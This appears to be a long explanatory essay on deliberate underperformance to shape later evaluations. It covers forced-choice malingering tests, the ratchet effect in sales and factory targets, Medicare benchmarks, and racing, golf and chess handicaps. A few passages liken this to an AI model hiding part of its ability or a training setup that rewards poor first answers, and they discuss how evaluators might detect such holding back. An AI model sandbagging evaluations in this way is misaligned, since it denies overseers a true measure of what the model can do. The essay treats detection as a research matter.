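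The test can be very persuasive in a single case. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a man suspected of theft who claimed an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man chose the wrong set in all of more than ten trials. The chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, so he almost certainly could tell which set was worth more.

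Steffens and colleagues point out that faulty equipment or a systematic error by the examiner or listener can also produce scores below chance. If a technician swaps two response buttons, an honest listener with good hearing will get nearly everything wrong. Honest agents who share a misconception can also score below chance on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

A faker can pass the test by mixing right and wrong answers, and Orthey and colleagues report that 45–50% of fakers do so. In laboratory studies, the test catches 40–60% of fakers and clears about 95% of honest people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who claim to know nothing are lying. If the test catches half of them, it will flag 50 liars and 45 honest people, so a flag by itself proves little.

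Orthey and colleagues tried to detect fakers who mix right and wrong answers to look random. In their study, 73 students used this strategy to fake red-green colour blindness on 100 trials, each with a red and a green square. People trying to look random usually switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the standard test, given one faker and one simulated honest guesser, counting switches would identify the faker 69% of the time. In a second version, the researchers made the squares fainter on some trials, which should make no difference to someone who cannot tell the colours apart. The answers of 28% of the fakers varied with the faintness, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. Both methods do better than chance, but neither is accurate enough to prove that a particular person is faking.

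For improvement scores, guessing is usually the wrong comparison. A trainee who drops from 80 to 60 is still far above the 25 expected from guessing, and so is an AI model that hides only part of its ability. The evaluator can still apply the test to a small set of easy questions. A guesser would get all of 20 four-option questions wrong only 0.3% of the time. If the trainee does so on easy questions, that figure is not the chance that she was guessing, but it is strong evidence against guessing, provided the evaluator chose the questions in advance. If he searches through enough groups of 20 afterwards, he will eventually find one with a very low score, even on an honest trainee's test.

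### A measure the agent did not expect to count

An evaluator can also compare the score with work the agent had no reason to spoil. Suppose the trainee scored 60 on the autumn test, but her ordinary work from the same week would earn an 80 on the same scale. If luck affects both marks as much as before, only about 9 in 1,000 honest people would show a 20-point gap in that direction.

This comparison can reveal a modest drop by a single agent, which the other tests usually miss. But the two measures are rarely equivalent. The agent may be nervous in examinations, or a colleague may have helped her with the work. The employer can partly allow for this by checking how large the gap usually is for people on fixed pay.

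A careful agent who expects the evaluator to compare her test score with her ordinary work will hold back at work too, although weeks of poor work may harm her much more than one poor test. Once the evaluator acts on the comparison, he also can't surprise the next trainees with it, because they will know that their ordinary work counts.

### Proxy failure as a general theory

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues argue that any measure used to reward or select agents is at risk of this kind of decay, which they call proxy failure. A proxy is something an evaluator measures because the real goal is too hard to observe.

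John and colleagues open with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a cent for every rat's tail to reduce the number of rats. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats. Pressure towards such a failure, they say, requires that results on the proxy have consequences for the agents and that there be ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. An improvement bonus meets both conditions, because a spoiled autumn answer raises the trainee's pay without teaching her anything.

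The theory can apply even when no one is scheming. John and colleagues describe dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of the brain's proxies for value. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, which strengthens the habit of taking them regardless of how they affect the person's health. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model whose training rewards a poor first answer.

Pressure does not always lead to failure. A firm that keeps rewarding the wrong thing may lose money until it changes the rule or goes bankrupt, but a public institution may keep rewarding it for years. John and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general formal model, and their theory cannot predict how many trainees will spoil a test. The theory is a reason to check a measure regularly, but evaluators still need the calculations and comparisons to find out whether anyone is holding back.

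Several commentators question what counts as failure. Pernu observes that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and would use the language of control engineering instead of talking about goals and agents. Nonacs argues that some of the biological examples are not failures once one identifies the true goal. John and colleagues reply that failure always depends on whose goal one has in mind. If the trainee deliberately gives up 20 points in autumn and scores 80 in spring, she defeats her employer's goal of measuring how much she learned, but he still has the skilled worker he wanted.

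Moldoveanu attributes proxy failure to agents who understand the task better than the evaluator does. That fits a trainee who knows which answers she is deliberately getting wrong, but John and colleagues point out that selection can also produce proxy failure among agents with no understanding. Watve adds that several parties may gain from the same distorted measure. For example, inflated citation figures can benefit both a scientific journal and its authors, and a chart of rising output can make both a worker and her employer look good.

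Kapeller and colleagues object that proxies can also fail when nobody is exploiting them. In response, John and colleagues distinguish open failure, in which a proxy is poor for other reasons, from closed failure, in which rewarding the proxy makes it worse. They warn that the two can need opposite remedies, because relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. For example, a larger bonus for improvement may still encourage trainees to study if the scores are noisy, but if trainees are holding back on the first test, it pays them more for each answer they get wrong on purpose.

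## Setting work targets from past results

Suppose a saleswoman sells 120 cases in a year against a target of 100, and her employer must then set next year's target. He can base it on her result, on what comparable salespeople sold, or on a fixed standard, such as an estimate of what her territory can yield. He can also promise to leave it at 100. The more he uses her 120 to raise the target, the less she gains by selling so much.

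### Early accounts from workshops and factories

Workers described this problem long before economists modelled it. In *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, Mathewson (1931) used ethnography, closely observing non-union workers in their own surroundings. Union rules therefore cannot explain what he saw. According to Bojilov and colleagues, he concluded that workers held back mainly because good output led their superiors to expect more. One worker told him that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

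Donald Roy measured the loss while operating a drill in an American machine shop, a job he had taken as a student to pay for his studies. *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), a French translation of his 1952 article, draws on ten months of notes from the shop in 1944 and 1945. He wrote most of them from memory at the end of the day, and told neither the managers nor his workmates about his research.

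The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. Roy produced enough to earn at least that much in about half of his piecework hours, and in nearly three quarters of those he earned between $1.25 and $1.34. He earned more than that in only an hour and a half out of 1,351. His workmates had taught him to stop there. Jack Starkey, a skilled operator, told him that if anyone turned in work worth $1.50 an hour, the Methods Department would retime the job the next day and halve the price. Starkey said that two operators had once competed to see how much they could turn in, and the price was halved when they reached $1.65.

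Roy tested how fast he could work and found 20 jobs on which he could have earned more than $1.30 an hour. He estimated that he wasted 286 of the 786.5 hours he spent on them, or 36%, by keeping to the ceiling. Some of his top speeds came from short trials, so the estimate may be somewhat high. For one job he used a rate of $2.55 from a single hour, although he averaged $2.04 over a full day. Using the daily figure for that job would reduce the estimate by about 14 hours.

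In the other half of his piecework hours, Roy's output was worth less than his guaranteed pay of 85 cents an hour, often only 35 to 54 cents. He calls this goldbricking. When a job could not bring in much more than the guarantee, he eased off and took the guaranteed pay. A promise never to cut prices would not have changed this, but a higher price for the job might have.

Roy also warns that the constant talk of price cuts does not prove that fear of them caused the ceiling. To find out, he says, someone would have to reduce the fear and see what happened to output.

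Joseph Berliner could not study Soviet factories directly, so for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) he drew on published Soviet material and interviews from seven months among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20–50% of his basic salary. The director therefore needed to meet this month's target while keeping the next one achievable.

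Producing less was only one way to do that. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, managers who expected higher targets ordered more materials than they needed and kept asking for new investment. New capacity did not count as part of the factory until a state committee certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way. Bain, Miller and colleagues question the usual view that such managers always produced less than they could in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*. A manager about to miss his bonus had a strong reason to raise output, even if that made the next year's plan harder.

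### Experiments in which targets could rise

Unlike Roy, experimenters can change what workers expect. Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999) had Chinese students and managers play planners and firms in a laboratory. Brahm and Poblete, in *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, report that these participants worked harder when the experimenters introduced incentives. Once higher output began to bring tougher terms, the participants gradually cut back, and they did so much faster when the researchers had led them to expect the tougher terms. People seem to need time or a warning to see how their current output affects their later targets.

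Cardella and Depew used a real work task in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016). According to Bojilov and colleagues' summary, people held back when the experimenters measured each person's output. When only the group's output counted, people held back only if they could talk to each other. One person holding back does little to lower a group total, so each member would rather leave it to the others unless they can agree to do it together.

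The sharpest contrast comes from an experiment on competition by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011). Employers could not see workers' ability, but could change the terms after observing output. Competition nearly removed the ratchet effect, whether market conditions favoured workers or employers. An able worker can leave if the target gets tougher when employers compete for workers, and workers who compete for jobs have little surplus pay to protect. Competition may also explain why a study of farm contracts by Allen and Lueck found no ratcheting. CCU, the Chilean drinks company, is the main producer in its market, so its salespeople have fewer other employers to move to.

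Bellemare and Shearer ran a field experiment with tree planters paid piece rates. They told some workers that the rate would go up if average productivity over the first few days was below a benchmark. They gave others an unusually high rate and said it would go down if earnings were too high. Effort fell by around 20%. This comes close to the test Roy wanted, but it shows how people respond to a warning about the next few days, and they may respond differently to a target that will last for years.

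Brahm and Poblete ran an experiment with 53 salespeople at CCU in August and September 2013. In two regions they raised the goal for spirits by 15% and lowered the goal for wine by 15%, and in two others they did the opposite. They swapped the changes in the second month. The salespeople did not know about the experiment. Because their commission depended on sales divided by the goal, a lower goal made each extra bottle worth more. If the goal for wine falls from 100 to 85, an extra unit adds about 1.18 percentage points to the ratio instead of 1.

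On average, the mix of wine and spirits did not change, because salespeople under different supervisors reacted in opposite ways that cancelled out. Brahm and Poblete used 25 months of earlier records to estimate how strongly each supervisor raised goals after good sales. If a salesperson beat a goal by 10%, the next goal went up by 1.3% under the mildest supervisor and by 10% under the strictest. Salespeople whose supervisors had little history of raising goals sold relatively more of the product whose goal had fallen, while those with strict supervisors sold relatively less of it, as if they were trying only to meet each goal.

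Newcomers in their first year behaved as if they did not know that goals would rise. The study's main weakness is that the researchers randomized the goals but not the supervisors, of whom there were only nine during the experiment. Strict supervisors may have differed from mild ones in other ways that affected sales.

### Using the worker's own past result

An employer learns most from a past result when he knows little else. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, uses a standard formula for how much of a surprise to build into the next target:

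share = u² / (u² + n²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the employer's uncertainty about what the worker can achieve, and n is the standard deviation of the luck in one year's result. Suppose the employer expected 100 cases, the worker sold 120, and n is 10. If the employer has known the territory for years and u is only 5, the share is 0.2 and the new target is 104. If he took over last month and u is 20, the share is 0.8 and the target is 116. Staff therefore have the most reason to hold back under a new employer, because he has the most reason to raise the target sharply after a good year.

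In Hwang's model, the ratchet effect is weaker when workers help set the target, because they can argue against a steep rise. It is also weaker when results are noisy enough, because the employer relies on them less. However, the employer then learns less from the results.

Hwang suggests that basing the formula on a long record of results should also weaken the effect, since each new result has only a small weight. This is true of next month's target, but small weights can add up over many months. Under the CCU formula, each extra case sold adds a full case in total to later targets.

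The best estimate of how much ratcheting reduces sales comes from a later change at CCU. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set goals at their discretion. On average, a salesperson who beat the goal by 10% got a goal about 6% higher the next month. The company then moved these units to its formula. Bojilov and colleagues compared salespeople whose supervisors had raised goals sharply with those whose supervisors had not. The more ratcheting people had faced before the change, the more their sales improved. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation, which would take about 3.4 percentage points off that 6% rise, went with 19% higher sales on average.

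Moving from no ratcheting to some did twice as much damage as moving from an average level to a high one, so employers who only soften a harsh rule may gain less than they hope. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that ending ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34–39%, which they treat as an upper limit. Nobody in the data moved to goals that ignored past sales, since the new formula uses them too. The company also reorganised its sales units in the same month. Everyone in the comparison went through the reorganisation, but the comparison cannot fully rule out that some of them benefited more for other reasons.

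*The Ratchet Effect*, by Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), reaches a very different conclusion about senior managers and executives. They use a mathematical model to show that older tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none. One difficulty is that a higher target can be easier to reach. If the saleswoman wins a large customer this year, she may be able to sell 130 cases next year with the same effort that 120 took this year. A target of 125 would then be easier to reach than this year's 120 was, so she would have had no reason to turn the customer away.

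Their own test relies on how hard managers think their next target is, and managers saw it as easier after good results. The finding was stronger where successful managers knew more about future results than others did, and where long-term promises were more credible. They therefore reject the ratchet effect for these managers.

Perceived difficulty is an imperfect measure, because a good year may make a manager more confident. Still, the two studies need not conflict. A supervisor who almost automatically raises a monthly goal gives a salesperson little chance to benefit from success, whereas an executive may work under an understanding that lasts for years.

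### Using the results of peers

A worker has less reason to hold back if her target depends mainly on others' results. Suppose nine other salespeople have similar territories, and the employer bases 20% of her next target on her own sales and 80% on their average. Selling an extra case then raises her next target by 0.2 cases instead of one. The employer can also judge her result better by comparing it with the others'. If all ten sold about 120 cases after a hot summer, the weather probably explains her success.

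*Year-end slacker or year-round performer*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a study of this approach by Casas-Arce, Matějka and their colleagues. They studied a European government agency with 354 units that helped the long-term unemployed find work. The agency judged unit managers mainly by how far they reduced welfare payments. It sorted the units into 12 peer groups with similar economic conditions, and the researchers checked how closely the results within each group moved together.

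When the agency set new targets in the well-matched groups, it relied more on peers' results and less on the manager's own. Managers in these groups kept up their performance through the fourth quarter. In the poorly matched groups, where a manager's own result counted for more, those who met their targets early tended to slow down. The year-end was the same for both, so the calendar alone cannot explain the difference. But units were not assigned to good and bad matches at random, and those in unusual districts may have slowed down for local reasons.

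Peers' results help an evaluator separate a manager's work from the conditions everyone faced last year, but they do not predict next year's economy. The study, which covers 2007 to 2010, shows this limit. After the units did well in 2007, the agency made the 2008 targets tougher. By 2009 the recession had deepened and managers were spending more than expected, and the agency eased the targets for 2010.

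An employer can use the same comparison to decide whether a gain will last. IESE Insight's *The Tao of target setting* reports on a study by Aranda, Arellano and Dávila, who followed 376 branches of a travel company over five years. The branches were similar in size and sold the same products. If new technology improves results at every branch, it makes sense to raise all their targets, and no single branch could have prevented the increase by holding back. If one branch did very well because its staff worked exceptionally hard, they probably can't keep that up, and a much higher target would punish them for the effort. The researchers conclude that targets based on comparable peers work better than targets based only on a branch's own past.

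Workers can lower peer targets by holding back together. If all ten salespeople sell 10 cases fewer, all ten targets fall by 10. Cardella and Depew's participants did this once they could talk, and Roy's workmates enforced their ceiling with warnings. Peer targets also don't account for differences in workers' situations. If the largest employer in the saleswoman's town closes, she cannot reach a target based on the average of nine healthy territories, and she may stop trying.

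### Setting a fixed standard

A fixed standard comes from a study of the job, such as how long a skilled person needs to drill one hole. If the standard stays fixed, extra output today does not affect tomorrow's target, and the worker keeps the full reward for it. However, the employer cannot use results to correct the standard, so he has to set it accurately at the start, and the people who know the job best may not want it to be accurate.

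A veteran whom Roy calls Old Pete described how he handled the men who timed his work. On one job he could easily have made $20 a day, so he ran the machine at its lowest speed. On another he had a lot of trouble while they were timing him, and they set a price of $35 for a hundred pieces. Even after they cut it to $19.50, he could make $9.50 a day. The timing was an early test, and doing badly on it brought a very large reward later. An employer can make such a test harder to manipulate by timing several people, or by timing the machine without the operator.

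Standards can also be too strict. Over ten months, the shop gave Roy about 75 different jobs, and he earned the guaranteed 85 cents on only 31 of them. He did most of the jobs just once, so inexperience explains some of the failures. But once he decided that a price was hopeless, he stopped trying, and the employer could no longer tell from his output whether the price was slightly too low or far too low.

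### Promising to leave the target alone

An employer can use past results to set a target once and then promise not to raise it. In theory, this removes the worker's reason to hold back, but only if she believes the employer will neither break the promise nor find a way around it.

Roy quotes John Mills, a former telephone engineer, who found that the Western Electric Company deserved its reputation for never cutting a piece rate. But when a job paid more than intended, the company asked its engineers to redesign the work and then set new terms for what was now a new job. Roy's workmates expected much the same, and warned him that a different drill size would be enough of an excuse. For a promise not to cut rates to be useful, the employer therefore has to specify what counts as a new job and what happens to pay when the equipment changes.

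Employers and workers can also reach an unwritten understanding. In their research on target revisions, Bol and Lill describe arrangements in which a superior deliberately does not raise the target by the full amount after a good year, so that subordinates keep some of the benefit of hard work or temporary luck. This is easier when the superior can tell why the result was good. Data from peers help, as does knowing that results in the business often fluctuate, which makes a claim of temporary luck more believable. Where such information is scarce, trust built over a long relationship can take its place.

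Research on trust between managers and subordinates suggests that when a worker beat a target, managers raised the next one by roughly 27% of the excess where trust was high, compared with 60% where it was low. If a worker with a target of 100 reaches 110, the new target would be 102.7 with high trust and 106 with low trust. Trust may not be the whole cause, however, because workers probably trust a manager more after he has left their targets alone for several years.

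An employer who promises not to raise a saleswoman's target because of her results can still use those results for other purposes. If she sells 120 cases, he can order more stock, as long as he doesn't also give her a harder target. But he must keep the promise even if a stadium opens in her territory and makes the target easy to beat. He can limit this risk by making the promise for only three years, but in the third year she will again have a reason to hold back sales to keep her next target low.

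### Effort that workers only postpone

Low output early in a bonus period can look like holding back when the worker has only put off the work. Suppose a salesman earns a yearly bonus for selling 1,200 cases. He sells 80 a month through September and 160 a month from October to December, for a total of exactly 1,200. If next year's target depends on the yearly total, his slow spring did not lower it, though an employer who looked only at the spring would think he was hiding his ability. He may have preferred to work later, or waited to see whether he could earn the bonus.

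Someone who wants to keep their next target low tends to slow down after a good start. Hwang cites a study by Bouwens and Kroos in which retail shop managers with strong sales in the first three quarters reduced their effort in the fourth, then easily met the next year's target.

Moving results from one period to another is harder to recognise. Roy and the man who used his machine during the day kept a stock of finished pieces they had not yet turned in. One night Roy made 89 pieces, added 40 from the stock and turned in 129. A salesman can do something similar by asking a customer to wait until the first of next month to place an order. The records then correctly show a low figure for this month, but the employer still gets the sale a few days later.

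Daily sales at CCU show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Bojilov and colleagues analysed about half a million daily figures from 2017 to 2019 and compared each day's sales with how close the salesperson was to the monthly goal.

| Share of the monthly goal already reached | Daily sales compared with those below 80% |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | 8.3% lower |
| 90–100% | 11.8% lower |
| 100–110% | 18.1% lower |
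| 110–120% | 23.4% lower |
| Above 120% | 27.0% lower |

They interpret the slowdown as a response to ratcheting, and they control for the day of the month and for lasting differences between salespeople. Near the top of the table, though, the commission could also explain the slowdown. It follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches its cap at 125%, so salespeople would have less reason to sell more even if their goals never changed. The drop before 100% is harder to explain this way. Some customers may have bought early in the month and still have full shelves, or salespeople may be saving orders for the next month.

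An employer can check whether staff delayed orders or lost them by looking at sales after the bonus period ends. If sales rise in the first days of the new month by about as much as they fell at the end of the old one, staff probably delayed orders. If sales do not recover, the orders are probably lost. The employer can also move the end of the bonus period for some randomly chosen staff, without changing the dates when past results are measured. If staff postponed effort because of the bonus, the timing of that effort should shift with the new deadline.

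### Medicare's spending benchmarks

The Medicare Shared Savings Program in the United States uses elements of all four choices in one rule. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Doctors and hospitals can form an accountable care organisation (ACO), which takes responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a group of patients. If the ACO spends less than a benchmark and meets quality standards, it can keep part of the savings. A good result here is low spending, so an ACO holds back by saving less than it could.

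Agreements now usually last five years. When an ACO renews, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, calculates a new benchmark from the ACO's average spending in the three years before the new agreement. Suppose an ACO keeps half of what it saves and can make a one-off cut of $30 per patient in the last year of its agreement. It earns $15 immediately. But the three-year average falls by $10, which lowers the benchmark by $10 in each of the next five years, so the ACO loses $5 a year, or $25 in all. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth about $18 today, which is still more than the $15 gain. A lasting cut is more attractive, because the ACO continues to spend less after the benchmark falls. But unnecessary treatment can also bring doctors and hospitals fees, so they may gain from holding back through both the fees and a higher benchmark.

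CMS has changed the rule several times. In 2017 it began adjusting the benchmarks of renewing ACOs towards average spending in their region, and it later did the same for new ACOs. The adjustment works like a peer target, since an ACO's own savings have less effect on its benchmark. It also favours ACOs that were already cheaper than their neighbours and makes the programme less attractive to expensive ones, which may have the most to save. A November 2022 rule reduced the largest penalty for expensive ACOs from 5% of national average spending per patient to 1.5%.

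The same rule introduced two other changes for agreements starting in 2024 or later. One allows CMS to add back part of an ACO's earlier savings when it sets the new benchmark, generally half of the average over the previous three years, up to a limit. In the example, this restores $5 of the $10 reduction, which lowers the later loss from $25 to $12.50. The ACO earns $15 immediately, so it now gains overall from the cut. An ACO generally cannot collect both this adjustment and a favourable regional one in full, so some gain little from it.

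The other change affects how the benchmark grows during an agreement. CMS had been updating it with actual spending growth in the region and the country, so a large ACO that reduced costs in its region also slowed the growth of its own benchmark. One third of the update now comes from a forecast that CMS makes before the agreement begins. The ACO's savings cannot lower that part, but if costs grow faster than CMS predicted, the benchmark may be too low even for an ACO that has performed well.

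## Running handicaps and ratings in sport

Organisers set handicaps from past results, so a golfer with a poor record gets extra strokes, and even a few undeserved ones can help him a lot. Suppose two equally good golfers play each other, and luck moves each one's score with a standard deviation of 3 strokes. With equal handicaps, each wins half the time. If one of them held back in earlier rounds and now gets 4 extra strokes, he wins about 83% of the time. Handicaps are meant to make matches close, and a small advantage often decides a close match, whereas 4 strokes would seldom change the result between players of very different ability without handicaps. If the earlier rounds carried no prize, he gave up very little to get the extra strokes, so holding back is worthwhile by the test for two scores.

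### How a racehorse gets its weight

The British Horseracing Authority (BHA), which governs racing in Britain, has eleven handicappers who rate horses. According to the BHA's *Handicapping*, about 60% of British races are handicaps, in which better horses carry more weight. The BHA's *Guide to handicapping* explains that each rating point stands for one pound, so a horse rated 80 carries 14 pounds more than one rated 66.

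Most horses must run three times before they get a rating. The handicappers give each run a performance figure on the same scale as the ratings, and the BHA's *Translating performance figures into an initial handicap rating* states that the first rating will often be the highest of the three figures. Suppose a horse is good enough for a rating of 80, but its trainer arranges for it to earn figures of 65, 62 and 66. It will probably get a rating of about 66 and carry 14 pounds less than it should. It can also enter a race for horses rated 56–70, which it couldn't enter with a rating of 80. The trainer has to hide its ability in all three runs, because a single figure of 80 would probably put the rating at 80.

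Lowering a horse's rating below the range for a race may gain nothing. Geegeez's *Handicap Ratings in UK racing* quotes BHA guidance that in a race for horses rated 56–70, a horse rated below 56 would normally carry the same weight as one rated 56.

Once a horse has a rating, one bad run normally won't lower it, according to the BHA's *Adjusting a handicap rating*. The handicappers can raise a beaten horse's rating if they think it ran well, even if it fell near the end of a jump race. They also revise old figures when other horses from the same race run again. If a held-back horse finished just behind two rivals that then win good races, its rating may rise before it runs again. When the handicappers are not confident about a horse's form, they can refuse to rate it until they have more evidence.

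Ratings change every Tuesday, and a horse that wins before its rating changes usually carries a penalty in its next handicap. A trainer who has obtained a rating of 66 for a horse that should be rated 80 may therefore have only one race to use the full advantage.

Betting can make it worthwhile to hold a horse back for one later race. In *Examining Agency Conflict in Horse Racing*, Brown (2012) notes that trainers in the United Kingdom may legally bet, and that a trainer typically gets only 10% of the winner's prize when someone else owns the horse. The average winner's prize in a British handicap in 2011 and 2012 was about £7,400, so the trainer's share would be about £740. A £500 bet at odds of 10 to 1 would win £5,000. Poor results also lengthen the odds, so holding back can increase the winnings from a bet as well as reduce the weight the horse carries.

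### The duty to run a horse on its merits

British racing also has rules against holding a horse back. The BHA (2014) gives guidance to stewards, the officials who supervise a race. Under this guidance, the trainer must give adequate instructions for the horse to run on its merits, and the jockey must ride it accordingly. The stewards watch the recording and consider whether the jockey asked the horse for "timely, real and substantial effort" and rode for the best possible placing. If either answer is no, they should hold an enquiry that day instead of leaving it to the stewards at the horse's next meeting. According to the BHA's *Rules compliance*, officials can also review a race later, and the stewards can refer a case to a disciplinary panel.

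Both questions are about how the jockey rode, so a horse that tries its hardest on the wrong surface passes them and still earns a low rating. A horse's ratings on different surfaces can be very far apart without any cheating. The BHA gives the example of Alpha Tauri, who had won 11 races on artificial surfaces and none in 30 attempts on turf, and was rated 64 on artificial surfaces and 38 on turf. The handicappers can give such a horse separate ratings, and about 8% of horses in flat racing have them. But they need several runs on each surface to justify this, and a horse with only three runs has not had time to show the difference.

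### Evidence that trainers hold horses back

Racing writers assume that some trainers disguise a horse's ability, but evidence is limited, and the available studies do not show how often trainers do this to get a lower rating.

Brown looked for signs of manipulation in 559,383 runs in British races from 2005 to 2010. He used the betting odds to predict where each horse would finish, subtracted its actual position, and divided by the number of runners. For example, a horse predicted to finish first of eight that finishes fifth has missed its prediction by half the field. Horses owned by someone other than their trainer were less consistent by this measure than horses owned by their trainer, even after he allowed for age and the class of race. Brown interprets this as a sign that trainers make other people's horses run badly one week so they can bet on them at better odds the next.

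Trainers may also take less care of other people's horses, and care that varies from week to week would make results vary too. Brown finds that, relative to the odds, trainers' own horses finish about 0.35 places higher than other people's. The gap falls to 0.07 places once he allows for differences between trainers, so a small number of trainers may be responsible for most of it. *My Kingdom for a Horse*, a study of 8,000 racehorses in New Zealand, finds that clients' horses did no worse on average than trainers' own. Neither study tests whether a horse runs badly before it gets a rating and well afterwards.

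The BHA's figures give a little evidence against widespread success. In 2017, 71% of rating changes were drops. If many of those drops followed deliberately bad runs, one might expect the horses to start winning, but they won less often than horses whose ratings rose after a defeat. The comparison is weak, because most horses whose ratings fell were presumably slow or out of form, and a few held-back horses among them would hardly change the average.

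A better test would follow horses from their third run to their first handicap. Young horses improve with experience anyway, so the test would also need a comparison group whose early runs did not affect the weight they later carried, such as similar horses that went on to non-handicap races.

### Close races and sabotage

Handicaps can cause a different kind of trouble even when every rating is accurate. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, argue that making a contest closer also makes it more worthwhile to hinder a rival. In their model, two players compete for one prize, and

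output = ability + effort − α × rival's sabotage + luck

where α is below 1 and sets how much damage a unit of sabotage does. The player with the higher output wins. An extra unit of effort is worth the prize multiplied by the amount that it raises the chance of winning, and an extra unit of sabotage is worth α times as much.

Suppose the difference between the two players' luck has a standard deviation of 10, and one player is 20 units better than the other. An extra unit of effort by either player then raises his chance of winning by only about half a percentage point. If a handicap makes them equal, the same unit adds about 4 points. With α at 0.5, a unit of sabotage has half the effect of a unit of effort, so it adds about a quarter of a point without the handicap and 2 points with it. The handicap therefore gives both players more reason to try hard and more reason to sabotage each other.

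Brown and Chowdhury tested this on 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, of which 11,766 were handicaps. The handicaps did make races closer, as the favourite won 27.5% of them, compared with 41.4% of the other races. To measure sabotage, they counted the cases in which stewards found a jockey guilty of interfering with another horse, for example by forcing it off its line, excluding those judged accidental. They found 787 cases in handicaps, about one per 15 races, and 312 in other races, about one per 25. That is 0.68% of runners in handicaps and 0.46% in other races. After they allowed for prize money, distance and other differences, the odds of interference were 1.57 times as high in a handicap.

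Horses in a close race also run nearer to each other, so they have more chances to collide. Brown and Chowdhury point out that horses with a good chance of winning caused a disproportionate share of the interference, especially in handicaps, even though handicaps bunch the slower horses together too. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because a jockey riding flat out to win may drift more often than one who is out of contention, without intending to block anyone. In a typical case from their data, the stewards suspended a jockey for two days for careless riding because he let his horse drift to the right.

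The horses that interfered finished 1.43 places higher on average than the betting odds predicted. Part of that may be due to the interference, and part may be because a horse running unusually well is more often in a position to get in a rival's way.

### Golf's best eight of twenty

In golf, a formula does most of the work that the BHA leaves to its handicappers. The R&A and the United States Golf Association (USGA), the sport's two governing bodies, launched the World Handicap System at the end of 2019. For a player with at least twenty scores, the R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation* gives this rule:

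Handicap Index = average of the lowest 8 of the last 20 score differentials

A score differential is a golfer's score for a round, adjusted for the difficulty of the course and the conditions that day. The formula for the handicap index uses the player's eight best rounds, meaning those with the lowest differentials. A higher index gives the player more strokes.

Two caps limit how far a player's index can rise above its lowest value of the past year. If a new index is more than 3 strokes above that low, the soft cap counts only half of the excess over 3. The hard cap then stops the index from going more than 5 strokes above the low. The USGA gives the example of a player with a low of 10.0 whose best eight scores now average 13.4. The excess is 0.4, half of it counts, and the new index is 13.2.

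Suppose a golfer has twenty scores of 10 on record and begins to turn in scores of 16 on purpose. Each new score replaces the oldest one.

| Scores of 16 in the last 20 | Average of the best 8 | Index after the caps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 13 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 18 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

His first twelve bad rounds gain him nothing, because he still has eight scores of 10. If the formula averaged all twenty scores, the first bad round would give him 0.3 strokes, and twelve would give him 3.6. Once he has replaced all twenty scores, he has gained 4.5 strokes instead of the 6 he would get without the caps. If he had turned in scores of 20 instead, the soft cap would have reduced his index from 20 to 16.5, and the hard cap would have limited it to 15.

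The caps only slow him down. After he has spent a full year at 14.5, his low for the year is also 14.5. If he is still turning in scores of 16, his index can rise to 16.0, since that is only 1.5 strokes above the new low.

The system also has a rule for exceptionally good rounds, but it works better against large deceptions than moderate ones. A round at least 10 strokes better than the player's index takes 2 strokes off every score in his record, so the index falls at once, and the effect fades as new scores come in. Our golfer enters a tournament with an index of 14.5 and plays to his real ability of 10. That is only 4.5 strokes better than his index, so the 2-stroke reduction doesn't apply. His 10 does enter his record, but it is one of eight scores in the average and lowers his index by less than half a stroke. A racehorse that won as easily could have a much higher rating the following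 Tuesday.

The club's handicap committee can lower an index that looks too high even when the formula does not, but only if someone at the club notices. The lower figure then normally becomes the player's new low for the year, so the caps limit how far his index can rise above it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many golfers manipulate their handicaps. National Club Golfer (2026) reports that English golfers mentioned manipulation more than any other issue in their answers to a 2024 R&A survey. The R&A's *Rules of Golf* describes a perception among golfers in Great Britain and Ireland that a small minority of players manipulate the system. Both sources report players' beliefs about each other, and a golfer who has just lost to someone with a generous handicap may be too quick to suspect manipulation.

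Sometimes golfers gain from a handicap that is too low. Leading amateur tournaments admit only players below a certain handicap index, so a weaker player can get in only with an index that overstates his ability. Organisers who check only for inflated handicaps would miss him. Carroll reports for National Club Golfer that England Golf has begun a trial letting oversubscribed championships reject players with too many scores from general play (rounds outside competitions).

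### Rating floors and the Swiss Gambit in chess

Chess players have ratings, usually Elo ratings, that go up when they win and down when they lose, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Many tournaments have separate prizes for players below a certain rating, so a strong player can deliberately lose games in small events, where little is at stake, to lower his rating and then enter a bigger event in a weaker section.

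A rating floor limits how far a player can lower his rating by losing on purpose. The US Chess Federation uses floors based on past peak ratings. If a floor is set 200 points below a player's peak, someone who once reached 1950 can never drop below 1750. He can still enter a section for players under 1800, but not one for players under 1600. Unlike golf's handicap caps, such a floor does not loosen after a year.

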